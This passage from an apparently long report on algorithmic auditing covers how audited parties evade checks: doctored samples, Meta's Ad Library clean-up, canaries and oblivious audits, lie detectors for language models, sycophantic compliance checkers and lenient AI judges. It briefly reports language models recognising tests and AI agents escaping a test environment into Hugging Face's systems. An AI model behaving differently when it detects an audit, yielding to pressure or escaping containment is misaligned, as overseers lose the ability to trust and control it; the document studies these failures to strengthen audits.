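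Inspectors who have to rely on representativeness tests have less information. An inspector with census figures but no decisions, like the one in Fukuchi and colleagues' experiments, cannot calculate the true ratio or run any test that involves decisions. A company could probably get higher ratios than those in the table past such an inspector.

Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) write in *Access Denied* that companies mostly grant auditors access on their own terms, and that privacy is often a legitimate reason to hold data back. They simulated audits of two models, one predicting reoffending and one predicting healthcare coverage, and found that removing details from individual records or anonymising them can greatly increase the error in fairness scores. A company that shares too little data can therefore mislead an auditor without intending to.

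The authority gets the full dataset from the company on request, and a company willing to doctor a sample might also doctor the rest of the data.

### Who should draw the sample

Lafargue and colleagues advise auditors not to let the auditee choose the sample freely, and to keep the right to see the full data or ask for more of it. They also recommend using several complementary tests and call sample size the most effective safeguard in practice. Their results give more support to the advice on limiting the auditee's choice. With samples of 4,000 out of 20,000, the auditee could still reach 0.8 on three datasets, but an auditee with no say in the selection cannot use any of these methods.

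EU rules for auditing very large online platforms, published on EUR-Lex, require the auditor to choose the sample size and sampling method "without interference by the audited provider". The sample must be representative, and the audit report must justify both choices. New York City's law on automated hiring tools is looser. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), it allows a bias audit to leave out certain historical data, such as particular time periods, as long as the choice is publicly disclosed. Readers can then learn that data was left out, but they would need the missing data to see how leaving it out affected the results.

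A random draw protects the auditor only if the company cannot change the data afterwards or repeat the draw until it likes the result. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) describes a protocol that prevents both. The company first registers a cryptographic fingerprint of every record with several independent servers. A public source of random numbers, which neither side controls, then determines which records the company must reveal, and the rest stay private. Anyone can check that the revealed records match their fingerprints and are the ones selected by the draw.

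A company that can secretly redraw the auditor's sample is much more likely to escape detection. Suppose 10 of 1,000 records are fabricated or flawed and the auditor sees 100. Karamuk and colleagues calculate that the company escapes with probability 0.35 if it gets one draw, and 0.88 if it can make five and keep the best. Their protocol allows only one set of data under a name agreed in advance, so the company cannot secretly discard a bad draw as long as at least one of the servers is honest.

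The protocol cannot show that the registered records are all the records. *ZK-SR117* (2026), a design for proving facts about a bank's lending without revealing customers' data, reports this gap in its own first version. A bank could filter its loans before the random draw, and the proof would still be valid. The paper proposes drawing from a dataset that the bank has already committed to and that has its own regulatory safeguards. The bank would then have to plan the deception earlier and keep it consistent with other records.

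An auditor can also look for data that the company does not supply. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) compares the company's official audit channel with an independent source. The two sources don't have to match perfectly, as long as the auditor can estimate how much they would normally differ. In the lender example, a survey of rejected applicants might raise doubts about a sample in which women do unusually well.

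Even a well-drawn sample covers only the decisions in it. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, consider a company that replaces its model after the audit with one that gives the same answers on the audited records but can give any answers on the rest. When the two groups are equal in size, the demographic parity gap can grow by (N − B)/s, where N is the number of people whose decisions the company could change to widen the gap, B is the number of records audited, and s is the size of each group.

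For the lender, N is 4,000, the 2,500 refused men plus the 1,500 approved women. Even if the auditor chooses the best 1,000 records to check, the gap can still grow by (4,000 − 1,000)/5,000, or 0.6, from 0.2 to 0.8. This is a worst case because it assumes the company can build a model with any pattern of answers. In experiments with ordinary models, the gap grew by less than the formula allows, and larger audits reduced the growth without eliminating it. A company can also change its answers during the audit if it can tell which queries come from the auditor. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) tries to prevent this by hiding the audit queries among many others.

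## Systems that answer differently when they recognise an audit

In 2024, Japanese regulators were unhappy about scam ads on Facebook and Instagram. They could search for these ads by keyword in the Ad Library, a public database run by the platforms' owner, Meta. Meta's staff knew that the regulators treated these searches as a test of the company. Reuters described Meta's response in December 2025, based on internal company documents, and Interaksyon reprinted the story as *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026).

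Meta staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan used most to find fraudulent ads in its ad library. They then ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent from both the library and the platforms. After a few months, they wrote in a memo that they had found fewer than 100 such ads in a week and none in the last four days. The documents refer to Japanese users of the library in general, so Meta may not have known which searches came from regulators. The deletions would still have changed what regulators found if they searched for the same common terms.

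A Japanese legislator told a local news outlet that fraudulent ads were already decreasing. Japan did not introduce the rule Meta had feared, which would have required the company to verify every advertiser's identity. Meta estimated that verifying all advertisers worldwide would cost about $2 billion, plus up to 4.8 percent of its revenue. Another Reuters story, collected in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, put Meta's revenue from ads with clear signs of fraud at about $7 billion a year.

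Meta later used the method in other markets, including the United States, Europe, India and Brazil, with a list of keywords for each country. It also changed the library so that every new search triggered another fraud check on the ads that came up. An outsider who searched for scam ads could therefore cause Meta to delete some of them.

Meta's spokesperson, Andy Stone, told Reuters that there is nothing misleading about this, because the company removes the ads from its platforms as well as from the library. He said fewer scam ads in the library mean fewer on the platforms. The deletions did protect some users, but a drop in search results is a good measure of all scams only if the searches are a fair sample of all ads. Suppose 10,000 scam ads are running and the regulators' usual keywords find 500 of them. If staff delete those 500, the regulators find nothing, even though 95 percent of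 the scam ads are still running.

Stone also said that user reports of scams had fallen by half in a year. This is better evidence because it doesn't come from the searches Meta was cleaning. But the figure is Meta's own, and its value as evidence depends on how easily users can report a scam. In December 2026, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) listed inadequate reporting tools among Meta's failings. Meta "firmly" rejected the findings, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026), and said it had taken down 159 million ads in the past year.

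Independent researchers could help settle the matter by collecting ads as users see them. However, the European Commission has provisionally found that neither TikTok nor Meta gave researchers adequate access to public data (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). Taiwan has built its own AI system to scan ads on Meta's platform, and its scans should be harder to anticipate than a few keyword searches.

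In an older example, software in Volkswagen's diesel cars recognised the laboratory emissions test and cut emissions while it lasted. At Meta, employees rather than software recognised the test. Some language models also recognise tests, even when nobody planned for them to. In all of these cases, the deception depends on knowing which inputs belong to the test, so an auditor who can hide that is more likely to see normal behaviour.

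### Two answers out of 400

*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, published in August 2026 by Godinot, Azogagh, Ferry and Gambs, applies this idea to fairness audits. The company under audit has a model that makes yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to grant a loan. The auditor sends the company a list of people and sees only the answers it returns. The company can't choose who is on the list, as it could if it supplied its own sample, but it can recognise the audit and change some of the answers before sending them back.

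The auditor calculates the demographic parity gap, which is the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions:

d = p₁ − p₀

As in the disparate impact ratio, p₁ and p₀ are the two groups' approval rates. For the lender that approved 50 percent of men and 30 percent of women, the gap is 0.2. The auditor sets a tolerance, ε, and the company passes if the gap is no larger than ε in either direction.

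Changing one answer changes the rate for one group. In a group of 200 people, one answer is worth 1/200, or 0.005. The company does best to change answers in the smaller group, where each one counts for more, so the number it has to change is

m = (|d| − ε) × n_min, rounded up

where n_min is the size of the smaller group in the audit. With 400 queries split evenly between two groups, a company that exceeds the tolerance by 0.01 needs 0.01 × 200, or two changes. If one group made up only 10 percent of the 400, a single change would be enough. Even a lender with a gap of 0.2 and a tolerance of 0.1 would have to falsify only 20 answers out of 400.

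The company can put a small program in front of its model that overrides a few answers during the audit. It does not have to retrain the model or treat any real customer differently. Godinot and colleagues assume the company can change any answer, which is the worst case for the auditor. A company that could cheat only by training a second model might have to change more answers.

### Canaries

An auditor can catch some of this with canaries, which are queries whose real answers it already knows. It mixes them in with the others, and if the company's answer to a canary is different from the known one, the auditor has evidence of tampering. The probability of detection is

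P = 1 − (1 − qm/n)^k

In this formula, n is the number of queries the company answers and m is the number of answers it changes, so m/n is the chance that it changes any given answer. The number of canaries is k, and q is the chance that the company cannot tell a canary from an ordinary query. The formula includes q because a company that spots a canary will answer it honestly. Each canary exposes the company with probability qm/n, so the chance that all k fail is (1 − qm/n)^k. P is the chance that at least one works.

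Because the company changes only two of 400 answers, the probability of detection is about 2 percent with five canaries and q = 0.8. Fifty canaries would raise it only to about 18 percent.

Canaries are also harder to obtain than the formula implies. Godinot and colleagues mention paying people to label the queries, or putting the queries to the company's public service beforehand. Human labels give the right answer, but the auditor needs to know what the model would normally answer, and models make mistakes. The researchers' own model for the COMPAS data on reoffending was right only about two-thirds of the time, so a mismatch with a human label would often be an ordinary mistake rather than a sign of manipulation.

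Querying the public service avoids that problem, but a company that keeps logs could check which people on the auditor's list someone has already asked about and leave those answers unchanged, which lowers q in the formula. An honest company can also fail the check if it updates its model between the first query and the audit. This is a realistic worry, since Facebook changed its algorithm without notice during a 2020 study of political polarisation. The formula gives a detection rate but has no term for false alarms. Before accusing anyone, an auditor would therefore need to repeat its canary queries shortly before and after the audit.

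### How the oblivious audit works

Instead of collecting more canaries, the auditor can force the company to falsify more answers. In an oblivious audit, the company does not know which of its answers the auditor will read. The protocol has four steps.

1. The auditor and the company agree on a large list of people, the candidate set. Either side can propose it, and the other can ask for additions or deletions until the list represents the population well.
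2. The company runs its model on everyone in the candidate set, stores the answers in a table and sends the auditor a cryptographic fingerprint of the table. The fingerprint commits the company to its answers without revealing them.
3. The auditor draws a random audit set from the candidates, adds its canaries, and retrieves only those answers. The company cannot see which ones it retrieves.
4. The auditor calculates the gap from the retrieved answers, compares the canaries with their known answers, and gives its verdict.

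The retrieval step uses private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for reading an entry in someone else's database without revealing which one. In simplified form, the auditor sends a list of encrypted numbers, with a 1 for the entry it wants and a 0 for every other entry. The company cannot tell the ones from the zeros, but this kind of encryption still lets it do arithmetic on them. It multiplies each entry by its encrypted number and adds up the results. The unwanted entries become zero, so the encrypted total contains only the entry the auditor asked for, and only the auditor can decrypt it.

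The company has to process the whole table for each query, since skipping an entry would reveal that the auditor did not want it. This used to make the method slow. Godinot and colleagues use a recent version that does most of the computation in advance and lets the auditor check that the answers come from the committed table. A table of 128 kibibytes can hold about a million yes-or-no answers. One retrieval took about a thousandth of a second from a table that size and about 0.12 seconds from a table of one gibibyte.

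The company also gets some protection against outsiders copying its model from its answers. It has to prepare many more answers than in an ordinary audit, but the auditor reads no more than usual, so the company reveals little extra.

### From two changes to 220

Suppose the candidate set has 2,000 people, half from each group, and the auditor reads the answers for a random 400 of them without telling the company which ones. The gap between the groups still exceeds the tolerance by 0.01. The company can no longer adjust only those 400 answers, so it has to reduce the gap across all 2,000 and hope that the sample looks similar.

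They may not, because a random sample can easily show a larger gap than the full set. To be fairly sure of passing, the company has to push the gap well below the tolerance. The theorem in the study gives a number of changes that is enough:

m = (|d| − ε + √(2 ln(4/δ) / n_min)) × N_min, rounded up

N_min is the size of the smaller group among the candidates, here 1,000, and n_min is its size in the audit set, here 200. The gap d now refers to the whole candidate set, and δ is the risk of failure the company accepts. For a 95 percent chance of passing, δ is 0.05 and the square root is about 0.209. The company therefore changes (0.01 + 0.209) × 1,000, or about 220 answers.

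| | Ordinary audit | Oblivious audit |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the company prepares | 400 | 2,000 |
| Answers the auditor reads | 400 | 400 |
| Answers changed | 2 | 220 |
| Share of answers changed | 0.5% | 11% |
| Detection with 1 canary | 0.4% | 9% |
| Detection with 3 canaries | 1% | 24% |
| Detection with 5 canaries | 2% | 37% |

The share of changed answers matters more here than their number. With 20,000 candidates instead of 2,000, the company would need to change about 2,200 answers, but that is still 11 percent of the total, and five canaries would still catch it about 37 percent of the time. Godinot and colleagues recommend a large candidate set, which makes the company falsify more records but, by their own formula, doesn't make a canary more likely to find one. The improvement comes almost entirely from the safety margin of 0.209, which the company needs because it doesn't know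 which answers the auditor will read.

The theorem proves that 220 changes are enough to pass 95 percent of the time, but its margin is cautious, and it does not prove that a company making fewer will fail. If about half of each group gets a yes, a standard calculation of sampling error suggests that roughly 84 changes would give the same chance of passing. Five canaries would then detect the manipulation about 16 percent of the time, which is still eight times the rate in the ordinary audit but less than half the 37 percent rate with 220 changes.

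A company in this position might not bother to cheat, since by the same calculation it would pass about 40 percent of the time with entirely honest answers. An audit of 400 answers is too small to measure an excess of 0.01 reliably. Reading more answers would make the measurement more reliable, but a larger audit set also varies less from the full candidate set, so the company could pass with a smaller margin and fewer changes.

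The figure of 220 also requires a generous limit. The company has to bring the gap 0.209 below the limit, and a gap cannot be negative, so the limit must be at least 0.209.

### Results on real datasets

Godinot and colleagues trained models on three real datasets and measured the models' gaps for seven pairs of groups. The datasets were records of credit card customers, the COMPAS data, and HateDay, a collection of tweets for testing hate speech detectors. In each case, they imagined a company that wanted to hide half of its gap and an auditor that read half of the candidate set. They calculated how many changes the manipulation would take, without running it, and put the results into the canary formula.

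| Dataset and groups | Smaller group's share | Gap | Changes, ordinary audit | Changes, oblivious audit | Detection with 50 canaries, ordinary | Detection with 50 canaries, oblivious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit cards, gender | 40% | 0.028 | 38 | 152 | 20% | 36% |
| Credit cards, education | 18% | 0.044 | 27 | 107 | 15% | 27% |
| Credit cards, marriage | 46% | 0.009 | 14 | 56 | 8% | 15% |
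| Credit cards, age | 37% | 0.027 | 34 | 134 | 18% | 33% |
| COMPAS, gender | 19% | 0.148 | 20 | 79 | 44% | 68% |
| COMPAS, race | 34% | 0.164 | 39 | 156 | 68% | 90% |
| HateDay, language | 8% | 0.008 | 7 | 26 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The number of changes rises about fourfold, but the company prepares twice as many answers, so the share it changes only doubles, and low detection rates double too. With 5 canaries instead of 50, the best result in the oblivious audit is 21 percent, for race in COMPAS.

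These figures probably make the method look better than it is. The company aimed for an 80 percent chance of passing, but the theorem's safety margin was larger than the tolerance, so no number of changes could satisfy the formula. Godinot and colleagues note that this happened in some cases, for which they counted the changes needed to remove the gap completely. By their formula and the group sizes they give, it happened in all seven cases.

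A company would rarely need to go that far. For race in COMPAS, a standard calculation of sampling error suggests that about 94 changes would give an 80 percent chance of passing, compared with the 156 in the table. Fifty canaries would then catch the company about 75 percent of the time. The ordinary audit already achieves 68 percent, so the gain would be much smaller than the rise to 90 percent. The company needs only a small margin here because the sample is large and half of the candidate set closely resembles the whole.

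The method gives little protection when one group is small, as in HateDay. HateDay's gap is nearly the same as the gap for marriage in the credit card data, but its smaller group makes up 8 percent of the candidates instead of 46 percent, and the detection rate is 2.8 percent instead of 15 percent. An auditor would need more than 5,000 canaries to reach a 95 percent detection rate on HateDay, and an auditor that already knew 5,000 of the model's real answers could estimate a good deal from those alone.

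Godinot and colleagues advise auditors to choose an audit set with more equal groups. Dividing the canaries equally between the groups should also help. In HateDay, the company can remove the gap by changing 26 answers in the small group, about 0.9 percent of its answers, or by changing the same percentage in the much larger group. With 25 canaries in each group, the formula gives a detection rate of about 16 percent, however the company divides its changes between the two. Godinot and colleagues also suggest making the company commit to its answers for the smaller group first, which could force it to make its later changes in the larger group, where each change narrows the gap by less.

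### What the company can still do

The company doesn't know whose answers the auditor will read, but it knows who is in the candidate set, so it can use a fairer model for everyone in that set and its usual model for everyone else. The fingerprint in the second step would not reveal this, because it proves only that the table did not change after the company committed to it. The canaries are the only test of whether the answers came from the model that customers deal with, and they fail if the company can recognise them.

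An auditor could avoid the shared list by sending encrypted queries straight to the model, which would calculate its answers without decrypting the queries. Godinot and colleagues consider this approach stronger in principle but find it to require too much computation for now, and it often requires changes to the model. Their method needs only one encrypted calculation per retrieved answer, and it works with any kind of model because the company produces the answers in the normal way.

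The method would have limited use against the kind of clean-up Meta carried out. An auditor could hide which keywords it looked up in a committed copy of the Ad Library, so staff could not clean only those results. But Meta guessed what regulators would look for from the habits of other users, and it could still do that if the queries were hidden. The auditor would also have to choose its queries at random from a large set.

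### Access, data and computing power

An auditor without reliable canaries can try to detect false answers from other evidence. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) tests how much different resources help. In the experiment, the company receives a query and returns the model's response to a different input. The auditor has to decide whether a response is honest.

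The researchers trained 1,500 small neural networks, each on its own set of artificial data with five features per case. They used about 1,050 of them to train a detector, itself a neural network, and kept about 240 for the final test, so the detector was tested on models it had not encountered in training. For each query, the detector received one honest response and one false one. The false response came from the most similar input that the model classified the other way with about the same confidence, so that it would not look odd.

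They then varied the detector's data, computing power and access. They measured data by the number of queries put to each training model, from 1 to 1,400, and computing power by the detector's size, from 500 to 100,000 parameters. Access had five levels. At the lowest, the detector saw only the yes-or-no answer. The second level added the raw score behind the answer, and the other three added the model's hidden layers one at a time, starting with the layer nearest the output. Hidden layers hold the numbers a network calculates between input and answer.

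Goyal and colleagues measured success with the AUROC, which is the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen false response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

With only the yes-or-no answer, the detector stayed at about 0.50 however much data or computing power it had. Averaged over all amounts of data and computing power, the raw score added 0.08 and the last hidden layer added 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, and the first hidden layer, nearest the input, added another 0.05. More data helped up to about 100 queries per model, mostly when the detector also had access to the model's hidden layers. Beyond the very smallest size, a larger detector rarely helped.

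Access mattered most in this experiment, but even with the gains, the average score was only about 0.69. An auditor with that score would miss many false answers or accuse many honest companies. The average includes detectors trained on a single query per model, so a well-equipped auditor would do better.

The failure at the lowest level follows from the design of the test. An auditor can't tell from a bare "yes" whether the model's real answer was "no" without knowing something about that particular model. A canary provides that knowledge without access to the model's internals. The result therefore applies to auditors who have no independent way of learning the model's real answers. The detector also judged each response separately, so it couldn't check for inconsistencies between answers, and doing so might have made the outputs more useful.

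The simulated company made detection fairly easy for an auditor with full access, because it chose a substitute input that matched the model's confidence but did not try to match the hidden layers. An adaptive company could look for substitutes whose hidden-layer values also resemble the original's, or it could fabricate those values. Goyal and colleagues argue that faking many layers consistently is harder than flipping an answer, which seems plausible, but they did not test it.

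### When access helps less

Other audits need different resources. In a second experiment, Goyal and colleagues used detectors of different sizes to estimate the demographic parity gaps of 1,650 small networks that answered honestly. For all but the smallest detectors, raising the number of queries from 4 to 100 cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while access to hidden layers cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so more outputs make the estimate more accurate.

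An auditor measuring fairness may therefore need mostly data if it trusts the system's answers, and access or canaries if it doesn't. A regulator that sets the auditor's powers in advance will not know which case applies.

A third experiment used four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters and tested whether detectors could tell if a reply was a lie. Giving the detectors the hidden layer nearest the output raised their AUROC by an average of 0.13, and each layer further from the output added 0.01 or less. In this experiment, access to one hidden layer more than made up for having fewer examples, since detectors averaged 0.92 with one layer and 100 example conversations, compared with 0.90 with 3,000 examples and no hidden layers.

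The same detectors did much worse on kinds of lies they had not seen in training. With the most data and full access, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and for some kinds of lies more access made the results worse. The detector of false answers was tested on new models in its final test, but the company always cheated in the same way. If that detector does as poorly on new kinds of cheating as the lie detectors did on new kinds of lies, a company could evade it by cheating differently.

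### The case against giving auditors access

Companies object to giving auditors access mainly because it could expose trade secrets and personal data. Goyal and colleagues point out that outsiders have used even ordinary queries to work out details of a model's design, extract parts of its training data, train cheaper imitations, and find ways around its safety rules. Access to hidden layers would give a dishonest auditor more information to misuse, and an honest auditor could still suffer a leak.

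These risks are real, but they vary with the kind of access. The raw score gave the detector its largest gain, and it reveals far less than a copy of the model would. For language models, one hidden layer gave nearly all of the benefit. A company could offer that much and refuse the rest. Goyal and colleagues suggest that auditors and companies could bargain in this way, with extra data or computing power making up for some of the missing access. Extra data has limits, though. In their results for false answers, no amount of it helped a detector given only yes-or-no answers.

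Another compromise is for auditors to work at the company. After OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They could investigate only seven questions agreed beforehand and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report.

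Having auditors work on the company's premises protects its secrets, but it also makes their queries easy to watch. A company that logs everything an auditor does on its machines knows at least as much about the auditor's queries as Meta knew about the searches in its Ad Library. The auditor may therefore see more of the model but still not know whether it is behaving normally. The company could instead commit to its model's raw scores for a large candidate set, and the auditor could retrieve some of them without revealing which ones. This would combine hidden queries with the least demanding useful form of access, though neither study tested it.

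## Compliance checkers that yield to framing and pressure

The auditors in the previous section could query the system they were checking, but most online tools that tell companies whether they comply with the EU AI Act have only the company's own description of its system.

The Act bans some uses of AI, including most systems that infer employees' emotions at work, and puts strict requirements on high-risk systems. It sets transparency requirements for some other systems and few rules for the rest. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), whether an AI agent counts as high-risk depends on where a company uses it, not how it works. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) adds that the criteria are often abstract and leave part of the assessment to the company that supplies or uses the system. A company that wants to avoid the strict requirements therefore has some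 latitude in how it describes its system.

### What the checkers ask and return

*An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 public checkers, chosen from an initial list of 45. One of them had about 344,000 visits in May 2026. Most have users answer questions about where the company uses the system, its purpose, whether it reaches the EU market, and whether it has sensitive functions such as biometric identification. The checkers then return a report with a risk class and a list of duties.

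| Type of checker | Number | What the company supplies | Covers bans and high-risk classification | Covers detailed duties for high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branching questionnaire | 6 | Answers that determine the next question | Yes | No |
| Fixed questionnaire | 2 | Answers to the same list of questions | Yes | Mostly, in one of the two |
| Chat assistant | 2 | Messages in a chat | Yes | Yes |
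| Technical tool | 2 | Documentation or test results | No | Mostly |

The detailed duties include data governance, human oversight and cybersecurity. A few multiple-choice questions cannot show whether a company meets them, which is probably why most questionnaires only assign a risk class.

The questionnaires follow fixed rules, so the same answers should always lead to the same result. An LLM-based checker is less predictable. Given the same prompt, one of the two chat assistants, a customised version of ChatGPT, wrongly classified a system as prohibited when running on GPT-4o but correctly classified it as high-risk when running on GPT-5. The other chat assistant mostly follows a script, so the study has very little evidence about checkers that reason freely.

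### 48 reports but no accuracy rate

Tao and colleagues wrote six test cases: emotion recognition at work, CV screening, a shop's chatbot, a general-purpose AI model, a spam filter and a model used only for research. They entered each case into the eight questionnaires, which produced 48 reports.

They did not calculate how many reports gave the right risk class or how often the checkers disagreed. They explain that the legal answer can depend on details and exceptions, so they did not set a definitive answer for every output. But they published the reports, and a lawyer could use them to calculate both.

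They mainly measured the reports' content and wording. Average report length ranged from 46 words for one checker to 1,023 for another. On average, 65 percent of a report's sentences contained a hedging word such as "may". Some caution is reasonable in legal guidance, but the reports often didn't specify which missing fact would settle the question, so a company can read the hedged sentences in whichever way suits it.

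The study also found that one questionnaire wrongly classifies any system with real-time biometric identification as prohibited, although the ban covers only certain uses by law enforcement. A private company with such a system has to select "none of the practices mentioned" to continue, so the checker in effect requires an inaccurate answer. None of the 12 tools visibly checked whether a user's answers were complete or consistent before reaching a legal conclusion.

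Other studies have measured accuracy, but on different tools. *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026) had an LLM-based system classify AI systems from short descriptions. For the high-risk class, the LLM-based system scored 0.85 out of 1 on a measure that combines missed cases with false alarms.

In *AIReg-Bench*, Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2025) tested whether LLMs can judge compliance from technical documentation. They used an AI model to write 120 excerpts about fictional high-risk systems, and three legal experts rated each excerpt from 1 to 5 for its likely compliance. Ten LLMs then rated the same excerpts. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was within one point of the median expert rating on all but seven excerpts. The experts sometimes disagreed sharply with each other, giving one excerpt about credit scoring a 1 and two 5s.

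Neither study tested descriptions that a company had written to get a better result. Marino and colleagues mention the possibility as a risk.

### One system, two truthful descriptions

Tao and colleagues list strategic use among the threats to compliance checkers. A user could leave out facts, choose vague words, or keep arguing with a chat assistant until it gives a more favourable answer. They did not measure how often these tactics work.

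Their only evidence about pushback is a single conversation, in which the checker wrongly classified a system as prohibited, then changed its answer to high-risk after the user objected. The objection improved the answer. The conversation shows that the checker's verdict was unstable, but not that a company could talk it out of a correct one.

Selective description needs no argument at all. Suppose a company sells software that predicts how well job applicants will perform and ranks them by score. Recruiters can read every application, but they rarely look beyond the first page of the ranking. The company could describe the product in either of these ways:

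- **Full description:** "Our software scores job applicants on their likely performance and ranks them. Recruiters usually contact people on the first page."
- **Selective description:** "Our software helps office staff organise incoming documents. It extracts key information and suggests an order for review. A member of staff makes every decision."

Every sentence in the selective description is true, but the description leaves out that the documents are job applications, that the software scores people, and that the order largely determines who gets an interview. The full description indicates a high-risk system, while the selective one could be read as describing ordinary office software.

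A questionnaire would make part of this harder. If it asks whether the system helps select job applicants, the company has to say yes or lie. Later questions leave more room for interpretation. The Act makes an exception for some systems in high-risk fields, such as those that only do preparatory work for a human decision, but not if they profile people. The company might tell itself that sorting applications is preparatory and never consider whether scoring applicants counts as profiling, which it almost certainly does.

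An honest company could make the same mistake, so a wrong answer is weak evidence of bad faith. *Self-Service or Not?* (2026), a study of practitioners who classified AI systems with a web tool, calls the rules "far from straightforward" to apply.

Misleading omissions are a familiar problem in financial auditing. *AuditFraudBench* (2026), which tests how well AI models detect accounting fraud, counts a passage as misleading if it leaves out important context, even when no sentence in it is false. For example, a company might credit rising revenue to customer demand without mentioning that it booked sales early. The people who labelled these passages had evidence from enforcement cases, but a compliance checker has no comparable evidence, so it cannot tell what the description leaves out.

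A company that does this only for its own use mainly misleads itself. The danger is greater when it shows the report to a customer, an investor or an outside auditor, who sees a professional-looking document but not the answers that produced it.

### Pushback from the user

Even when it has a full description, an LLM-based checker may favour the company. Developers train chat models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to rate agreement highly. This can make the models sycophantic, meaning they tend to tell users what they want to hear.

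Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, tested how eight models respond to disagreement. They collected multiple-choice questions that two models had answered differently. They then gave one model the other's answer, either next to its own for comparison or in a follow-up message from the user. That model's first answer was right about half the time. The table shows averages across the eight models.

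| How the model received the other answer | Gave up a correct answer | Corrected a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Side by side with its own, both with reasoning | 31% | 56% |
| Follow-up message with full reasoning | 45% | 66% |
| Follow-up message that only asserted the answer | 76% | 93% |

The bare assertion, a casual remark such as "The answer should be C", swayed models more than a full argument did, which suggests that many models were giving in rather than weighing reasons. GPT-4o mini went against the trend and held on to its answers better in a conversation than in a side-by-side comparison.

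Newer models seem much more resistant to pressure. In *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* (Wang, 2026), nine current models assisted an accountant who was auditing a fictional manufacturer. In each of six cases, the company had recorded $1.1 million less than the auditors expected for an item such as unpaid customer debts or warranty claims. Management gave two reasons, each explaining $550,000 of the gap, but had documents for only one. The evidence therefore supported an estimate halfway between the company's figure and the auditors', and the models reached it in 371 of 432 trials.

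Wang then sent the models a message that disputed this estimate without offering new evidence. When the client's chief financial officer called it too high, the models lowered it in 2 of the 371 trials. When a partner or colleague at the audit firm asked for a lower estimate, the six commercial models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, lowered it in 10 of 538 trials. But when the partner asked two smaller open models, Gemma 4 lowered its estimate in all 38 trials and Qwen3.8 in 43 of 48.

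For a compliance checker, the partner is probably the better comparison. The chief financial officer was recognisably the party under audit, whereas the person who argues with a checker is the user it is supposed to help. If so, a checker built on a leading commercial model might keep its finding when challenged, while one built on a cheaper open model might change it. But Wang's challengers sent one short message and gave no reasons, and a company that disputes its risk class would make legal arguments and could continue for an hour.

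### Telling the judge what its verdict will cause

A checker's instructions may also mention what depends on the result, such as a product launch. Gupta and colleagues found that such information made AI judges more lenient. Three judges each rated all 1,520 answers under each of four prompts. One prompt was neutral, and in the others the researchers told the judge that low scores would lead to retraining, that low scores would lead to permanent shutdown, or that high scores would lead to wide deployment.

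The drop from 33.1 to 23.3 percent mentioned at the start of the report was the largest in 72 comparisons on two safety benchmarks. Gupta and colleagues report an average drop of 2.2 to 3.5 percentage points, depending on the judge and the prompt, but their published detailed results for these benchmarks average only about 1.6 points. The judges became more lenient in 46 comparisons, became stricter in 16, and did not change in 10. The effect was clearest for borderline-harmful answers, where flags fell by an average of 5.9 points on one benchmark and 1.3 on the other.

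Some of this effect may have little to do with the stated consequences. The neutral prompt was a single short sentence, so the other prompts differed from it in length as well as content. In Wang's experiment, which included a control for this, even an irrelevant sentence about a meeting or an office move changed how often some models yielded. It is also odd that the promise of deployment to millions of users made the judges more lenient, when it should have made them more cautious.

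Gupta and colleagues also searched the written reasoning of one judge, DeepSeek-R1, for signs that it had considered the consequences. They found none in 4,560 judgments and concluded that reading a model's reasoning cannot reveal this bias. But the search terms included ordinary words such as "consequence" and "production". At least one of these would probably appear in thousands of discussions of harmful content, so the search may not have worked properly.

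Wang's models responded to incentives in almost the opposite way. When the chief financial officer hinted that the accountant might get a job with the client, the models referred the matter to a senior colleague in 611 of 742 trials, compared with 40 when the officer added an irrelevant sentence instead. However, a job offer from an audit client is a well-known threat to independence, and a sentence about a product launch would look much more innocent.

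The context might also include someone else's opinion, such as a note that the company's lawyers have already classified the system as low-risk. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested a similar note on AI judges that could run code and inspect files. The note claimed that an expert had already reached the opposite verdict, and it overturned up to 40 percent of the judges' correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the task.

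On four of the five sets of tasks, a false note that the work had failed did more damage than a false note that it had succeeded. A company's reassurance might therefore have less effect than the headline figure suggests. A confident claim that a problem existed also swayed the judge much more than a request to check for one.

### Who pays the auditor

A checker's operator has its own incentives, and the best evidence on these comes from human auditors. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential must submit a yearly audit by a private firm that they choose and pay. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year experiment with 473 of these factories and the state regulator, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

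Under the ordinary system, auditors reported many readings just below the legal limit. Independent engineers measured the same pollutants at the same places and found that 29 percent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the limit. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a typical textile plant would cost about 40,000. Some auditors probably did not take all the measurements.

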